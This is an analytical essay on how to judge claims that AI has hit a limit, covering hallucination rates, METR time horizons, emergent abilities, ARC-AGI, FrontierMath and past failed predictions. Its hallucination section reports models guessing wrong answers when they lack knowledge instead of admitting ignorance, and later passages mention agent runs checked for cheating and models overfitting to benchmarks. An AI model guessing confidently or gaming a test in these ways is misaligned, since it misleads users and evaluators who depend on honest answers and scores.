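Artificial Analysis reports that when Google's Gemini 4 Argon does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 4% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, that rate works out at more than 50%. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. The inevitability theorems apply equally to both models, so they can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is training, which can reward a model for guessing or for admitting ignorance.

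The rate can also change quickly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so GPT-6 Astra had not just become more cautious and given fewer right answers. Much of the older model's guessing was therefore fixable. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the revised test, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

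A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The net score is a better guide to overall reliability because it also counts right answers. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and declining leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 out of 100, although the revised questions are harder.

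Even Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer. Someone who can check every answer may well prefer it to a model that declines more often, but someone who can't may be better off with Gemini 4 Argon.

Hallucination rates from different tests can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, but its test used hard questions, and the rate was a percentage of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should say which questions it comes from and what it is a percentage of.

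## Reading the trend across successive models

When they lacked an answer, GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester can see this decline only by giving the same tasks to several generations of models, because neither a proof nor a test of one model could show it.

A failure that becomes steadily less common across successive models is probably fixable. Anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why the decline will stop. A steady decline in errors can be hard to see in success rates near 100%. If four successive models have error rates of 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, each makes half as many errors as the last, but their success rates of 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% make progress look as if it is coming to an end.

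A failure that persists across successive models is weaker evidence of a structural limit than it seems. Models from the same period share much of their training data and methods, so the same failure in five models may have one cause. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", persisted in larger models until researchers included reversed text in training. Faulty tasks can also cap every model's score at the same level, and a fixed token budget can limit the newest models most.

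Commercial models differ from their predecessors in size, data, post-training and tools all at once. A trend across them can therefore show that a failure is going away, but not why.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some failures seem to disappear suddenly once models reach a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, often with no sign of progress in between. If abilities appear without warning, repeated failures by earlier models are weak evidence that the next one will fail.

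Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose five successive models get 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% and 99% of digits right. If errors are independent, the models get whole ten-digit answers right about 0.1%, 3%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. The first two models seem unable to do the task and the last seems to have made a sudden advance, although accuracy per digit rose at every step. When the researchers rescored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps mostly turned into gradual improvement.

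The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in performance. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some benchmarks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with scores that register small improvements. Models can also learn suddenly within a single training run, as they did on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles.

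A jump caused by the scoring method can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a ten-digit number has no use for nine correct digits. It makes sense to record both partial-credit scores, which give early warning of progress, and all-or-nothing scores, which show when the model becomes useful.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. One reason to use length, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step procedure.

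1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, from a few seconds of work to about 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
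3. An agent built on the model attempts every task several times. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that needed a bigger token budget.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, shaped like a stretched S. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t).

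The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope s is how much it falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 16 hours. That is 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms throughout, which makes the same slope about 0.87.)

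| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

By the same formula, the 99% horizon would be about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from even. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular task in mind therefore learns more from trying it a few times than from the horizon.

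The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the agent's own working time is usually several times shorter. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task on this scale takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and may take less time for somebody who knows the code.

### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon grew. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Only the last row includes the correction.

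| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

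The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, leaving few to show where its limit was. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with this suite.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The new suite adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement, on which models did worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. In the old suite, too, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

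### What a tenfold rise in a year assumes

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would double 3.33 times in a year, which is about tenfold growth. If that rate held, a horizon of one working week would become ten weeks after one year and about two working years after two years. With the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025, it would grow only about elevenfold in two years. These extrapolations rest on several assumptions, including a constant doubling time.

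- Whatever drove the growth will continue. Companies have been spending more on computing and putting more of it into reinforcement learning, and neither can increase at the same rate forever.
- The chosen period is typical. In January, METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.
- Tasks that take months are like tasks that take days, only longer.
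- The human times are right, or at least wrong by the same factor at every length. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, growth will look faster than it is.
- The newer models don't owe their gains to larger budgets or better tools that the intended user won't have.
- The work that matters to the reader resembles the tasks in the suite, and the success rate is high enough for it.

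A careful forecast can go wrong within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster than the trend, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

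A forecaster should calculate the doubling time from more than one starting date and publish the range. They should name the tasks and the success rate, and state in advance which result would show that the trend had broken. It is also safer to forecast only a fraction as far ahead as the data goes back. A doubling time calculated from two years of models gives some guidance about the next six months but very little about the next five years.

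### How far the numbers can move

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depended on its own modelling choices. In one example, counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The model had sometimes failed easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope gently, and a gentle slope predicts more success on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

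*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR had treated each figure as exact, even when it came from a few attempts or a guess, and had ignored the people who tried a task and failed. The table combines the main results of both analyses.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
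| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | METR |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | About 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
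| A systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

Noise in the length estimates matters because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones METR overestimated. According to the March note, 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might well take five.

These corrections partly cancel, and METR's note found that most reasonable choices give results within the published intervals. The corrections also have little effect on the growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, horizons still double at the same rate, but models reach each level later. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error shifts the dates by a little over four months. The choice of 2019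 or 2024 as the starting date makes far more difference.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes people doubles. They dropped this assumption when analyzing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also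 predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

They do not dispute the exponential growth up to May 2026, where their data ends, but their result matters more for predicting future growth. Since difficulty levelled off once, it could do so again among tasks that take weeks, and the horizon would then shoot up with little real improvement. Difficulty could also rise steeply, which would make the horizon stall. METR's new suite covers longer tasks, but it uses estimated human times, which make it harder to tell whether either has happened.

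### No scale with equal units

Progress that looks explosive when measured as a time horizon in hours often looks steady on a general index of ability. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that nobody can say which picture is right, because capability has no scale with equal units. On the Celsius scale, each degree is the same amount of warming, but a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

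Lewis points out that if hours were units of capability, Opus 4.6 would, absurdly, be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, because it added 6.7 hours to Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon. Lewis argues that a measured horizon is close to an exponential function of the model's total score on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar when they calculated an ability score for each model. Once rescaled, the scores almost matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart. Growth is therefore roughly linear when measured by ability score and exponential when measured in hours of human work.

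Lewis also warns against treating agreement between measures as confirmation. Benchmark developers choose tasks that current models can nearly do, which can affect how fast progress appears to be on several measures at once.

The argument undermines statements such as "AI became ten times more capable this year", but the time horizon still has a narrower use. If a self-contained programming task takes an engineer ten hours, the curve gives an estimate of how likely the model is to complete it, whether or not equal steps along the curve are equal steps in capability.

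### Trends on other tasks

A trend in one kind of task can be a poor guide to another because developers train for some tasks more than others. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Even these two subjects can diverge. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

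The trend can depend as much on the test conditions as on the subject being tested. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without writing a chain of thought. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than three years.

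METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time may not be the right measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in understanding videos and across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A rise or fall in the time horizon in those fields could be weak evidence of which tasks a model can do.

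### Real tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which includes figures on how its agents did on research tasks from its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on these tasks than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original suite. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help.

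| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing a curve like METR's through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These figures are very rough because each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons are far outside both bands.

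Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the gap to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, and that conversion could account for part of the gap.

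Naam also raises the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which could explain much of the rest. If 15% of tasks of every length needed information that only the employee has, the earlier model with a slope of 0.6 would see its 50% horizon fall from 16 hours to about 10.6 hours, and its 80% horizon fall from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes. If 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. Comparisons at 50% are much less sensitive to this problem.

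The employees' familiarity with their own code probably widens the gap too, because two hours of their work may correspond to a much longer task for the newcomers METR timed. But the gap may also reflect a real difference between the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and real requests often have neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks there.

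The average also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running trained models. A single horizon for "AI research" would be misleading for both. OpenAI could find out how much of the gap comes from familiarity and impossible tasks by giving a sample of the same requests to newly hired engineers and recording how long they take and how many they finish without help.

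## How past claims of a limit turned out

An assessor can look at how earlier claims turned out, as well as at the trend across models. Computers have done many things that critics once called impossible, but much of what enthusiasts promised came decades late or has not come yet. When a supposed limit was overcome, it helps to know which change removed it.

### Perceptrons

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early kind of neural network. A perceptron has a set of simple detectors, each of which takes input from part of a picture. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't determine whether a picture has an odd number of black points unless at least one detector takes input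 from the whole picture.

In the smallest case, the perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights are a and b, and its threshold is t. To output "no" when both inputs are 0, it needs t to be at least 0. To output "yes" when either input alone is 1, it needs both a and b to exceed t. Then a + b is more than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1.

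The theorems are still true, but they cover only one layer of trainable weights. A second layer solves the small problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and a third turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers added power but suspected that the extension would be "sterile". They called this an intuition and asked for research to settle it, but many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers. A different architecture and a method for training it removed the failure. Using more training pictures or a bigger perceptron with the same small detectors would not have removed it.

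### "Language models can't plan"

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued from 2022 that language models cannot plan, and put the claim in the titles of several papers. They reasoned that a model uses about the same computation on every token, however hard the problem, so it can only recall something like the plans it has read. In 2024 they reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would have worked. They also replaced the words in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, with unrelated ones. This makes no difference to a planning program, but the language models' success rate fell below 5%.

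In September 2024, the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocks World problems and 52.8% of the reworded ones, but only about 24% of a harder set that needed 20 to 40 steps. The main changes from earlier models were reinforcement learning on chains of thought and more inference compute. Asking older models to think step by step had helped much less, so the training mattered as well as the extra compute.

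Kambhampati's reason held up better than the claim in the titles. He argued that a model answering at once would lack the necessary computation, which a long chain of thought supplies. Someone who had read only the titles in early 2024 would have been badly wrong by the autumn, but they would have known what kind of change to watch for if they had also read the reason.

### LeCun's accumulating errors

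Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a March 2023 debate that models which write one token after another were doomed. He reasoned that if each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He thought only a major redesign would fix this.

The arithmetic is right if no error can be undone. But *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle on which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000 tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer for good, a chain that long would avoid such an error about once in a million tries. The paper also quotes chains of thought in which Claude Opus 4.5 notices that its solution breaks a requirement and looks for another. Training that rewards correct final answers favours this habit, since a mistake the model catches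 only uses up some tokens.

The models that do this are still mostly transformers writing one token at a time, so the redesign LeCun thought necessary was not needed. They do still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, so that part of his argument holds. Futurism reports that LeCun also believes language models will never reach general intelligence and that researchers should instead build "world models" trained on physical data. That view could still be right even though one argument for it failed.

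### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. With enough training data, developers can make a system good at almost any single task, so Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver has to find the rule from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid.

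For years, scaling up language models hardly raised scores. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, reports that the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while language models grew about 10,000-fold. When ARC Prize (2025) launched that version, with harder puzzles in the same format, it again said that scaling up would not close such gaps. The third version, the puzzle games, followed in March 2026, when ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

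| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | | |
| Early 2024 | Best system | 34% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% | | |
| May 2025 | o3 (as released) | | 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
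| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last column exaggerates the jump between July and September because GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra's from the adapter. Even on the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's best score was eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The main sources of progress differed between versions of ARC-AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, told TBPN Digest (2026) that the first version went unbeaten for five years until reasoning models arrived, and that the coding agents of late 2025 beat the second. Chollet and colleagues emphasise refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the example grids and revises it. One such loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. On the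 third version, better memory between moves and better models both helped. Frieder, whose competition agent ran offline on a compressed open model, credits many small choices in design, inference and training rather than any single one.

ARC Prize's narrow claim, that scale alone would not be enough, therefore looks right. Its broader expectations were less accurate. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining efficiency gap on the first two versions needed "fundamental science and new ideas". ARC Prize also expected that even if an AI could finish the new games, it would need many more moves than people. But in September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

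### When the benchmark falls and the weakness remains

Critics reasonably reply that developers train for a famous benchmark until the score goes up, and that the weakness it was meant to test may remain. The Decoder has described ARC-AGI both ways. Its late 2025 headline, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, supported the critics' view, but a few months later it wrote that beating the first two versions had taken real breakthroughs.

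Some of the critics' evidence comes from the benchmark's own makers. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 6 "magenta" while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI does use magenta for 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark, so the model must have been trained on a lot of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were overfitting to the first two versions of the benchmark, "accidentally or intentionally", and that nobody could say how much this had raised the scores.

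Results from tiny specialised networks support the same conclusion. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026, close to the December 2025 score of Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model. A network that small, built for these puzzles, plainly has no general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, so a score of 35% can't be much evidence of that ability.

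If the critics are right, a model that does well on one version should do badly on the next, and that has happened twice. Even this autumn, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 said little about ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the second version, 83.9% and 81.7%. On the third they have 72.44% and 2.55%. (Different harnesses may account for part of that.)

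ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version was bound to start with a low score, even if models had become much more general and had only a few gaps left. How long scores stay low is more informative. They stayed low for about five years on the first version, but reached 89.2% on the second within 15 months and 99.9% on the third in just over five months. But developers may have started training for ARC-AGI sooner and trained harder with each version, which would also shorten this period.

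That explanation doesn't fit one result well. The scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by about 80 points without changing the model's weights. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. A model whose weights lacked the ability to work out unfamiliar rules could hardly have gained so much this way. However, the scaffold was designed for these games and may not help elsewhere.

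So the critics were probably right that scores on the first two versions overstated how well models coped with novelty, but wrong if they took this to mean that nothing had improved. The fourth version, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will be a better test. Faisal says it will require new ideas instead of known ones. If models that master ARC-AGI-3 do no better on the fourth version than models that score 3% on ARC-AGI-3, that will suggest their high scores came mostly from training for the test.

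### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of its hardest problems and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of harder, research-level problems, and the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% the following spring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

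OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so it is reasonable to suspect that it trained on them. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but it is hard to explain if the model had memorised the answers.

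Part of the later rise came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the original problems, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that all models' scores rose. The climb from 5% to 38% happened on the old version, so the repairs can't explain it. Most of the improvement was real, but companies don't publish the details that would show how much of it came from larger models, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

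Forecasters who had seen the scores rise still underestimated how fast they would keep rising. Around May 2026, users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 4% chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach 90% by the end of the year. It reached 90% about four months later.

### Abilities that came late

Overoptimistic predictions about AI are at least as old as mistaken claims of a limit. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997.

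Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and was carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025, but only within areas it had prepared for, which is a much smaller achievement than a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can.

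Demonstrations in the mid-2010s encouraged the optimism because cars could handle ordinary roads well. But people in the United States drive about 90 million miles for every death on the road, so a car can perform perfectly in demonstrations for years and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. The figure follows from the rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts, with each mile counted as an attempt.

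In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a different kind of mistake about radiology. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did get good at finding particular things in scans, and American regulators had cleared hundreds of such products by 2025, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology that same year. Hinton has since said that his prediction was too broad and should have been about reading images. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result, and a program that spots pneumonia does none of that. Even on images, a program trained at one hospital often did worse at another with different machines and patients. Training on more varied data can help with that problem, but it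 does much less to settle who is responsible for the result.

Some claims of success are only premature. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. By July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully say that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. It was then wrong to conclude from the October mistake that these models could only search the literature.

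### Collins on frontier science

A new claim of a limit appeared in September 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins accepts that computers make discoveries in "closed spaces" such as chess, mathematics and protein folding, where people already agree on the rules, the data and what counts as a result. At the frontier of science, researchers are still arguing about what to measure and what is noise, and they invent new language as they work it out. Collins argues that language belongs to groups, so a system that isn't a member of the group can't take part.

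The sociologist Harry Collins spent 45 years among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how he sent some of them a professional-looking paper that attacked their methods. They decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed off. They had picked up most of this judgement by talking to colleagues, and very little of it was written down.

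Their other example is an early type of laser. People who built one from the published circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's layout, with the capacitor mounted upside down above the bench. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, but builders could copy the layout without knowing that. A model that had read only the diagram would presumably have made the same mistake as the people who built from it.

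These are good examples of knowledge that text lacks, but they are weaker evidence that models can't learn it. Collins and Thorne say that models have no access to expert conversation partly because nobody invites them, and they imagine placing a model in a group of physicists to learn as Collins did. They think the model would first need a broad apprenticeship in physics. If that worked with existing models, the gap could be closed, largely by giving them access to expert conversation.

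The title is also too strong if taken literally. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented its own compact notation for the games, with terms for objects, rules and planned moves. Collins could fairly answer that nobody else had to understand or accept the notation, and getting other people to adopt a new term is the hard part.

More proofs in mathematics wouldn't count against Collins either, since his argument allows for them. It would count against him if a model proposed a new distinction or a new way to measure something in an unsettled field, specialists adopted it in their own work, and a record showed that no person had supplied the idea. That could take years. An easier test would be to repeat the experiment with the odd paper, this time using a batch of papers written after the model's training ended. Researchers could ask specialists and a text-only model which papers deserve attention,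 and see later which ones the field took up. If the model did as well as the specialists, it would be hard to argue that this judgement requires taking part in their conversations.

Fixing the test beforehand matters because Collins and Thorne have an explanation ready for any success. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. A year or so later, models got it right. Collins and Thorne deny that the models reason better, and say that people had written about the altered puzzle or developers had patched in the answer. They may be right about this puzzle, and a tester could check by using models whose training data ends before the discussion began. But their explanation looks doubtful as a general account of how models improve, because scores also rose quickly on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, and nobody has published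 solutions to those.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap from a surprising fact to a new cause, because they have no bodily experience to draw on. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) reported finding no case of a model making a conceptual discovery like Kekulé's of the ring structure of benzene. That report of a search is easier to defend than a claim about structure. The recent results in mathematics answered questions that people had already stated precisely, so they don't settle whether a model could do what Kekulé did.

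### Why there is no base rate

These cases are poor evidence of how often claims of a limit fail, because people remember the claims that failed spectacularly. Suppose critics made 100 claims and 20 failed within five years. If writers later recall 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 80 that held, three quarters of the remembered claims will have failed, compared with one fifth of all the claims. The same bias affects optimistic predictions. People often quote Musk's missed robotaxi predictions but rarely quote forecasts that came true on time.

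One success refutes the claim that AI will never do something, but no number of failures can confirm it. Nor can failures refute the claim that AI will do it eventually. The past cases also aren't independent. Reasoning models helped overturn the claims about planning, accumulating errors, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, so those four are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

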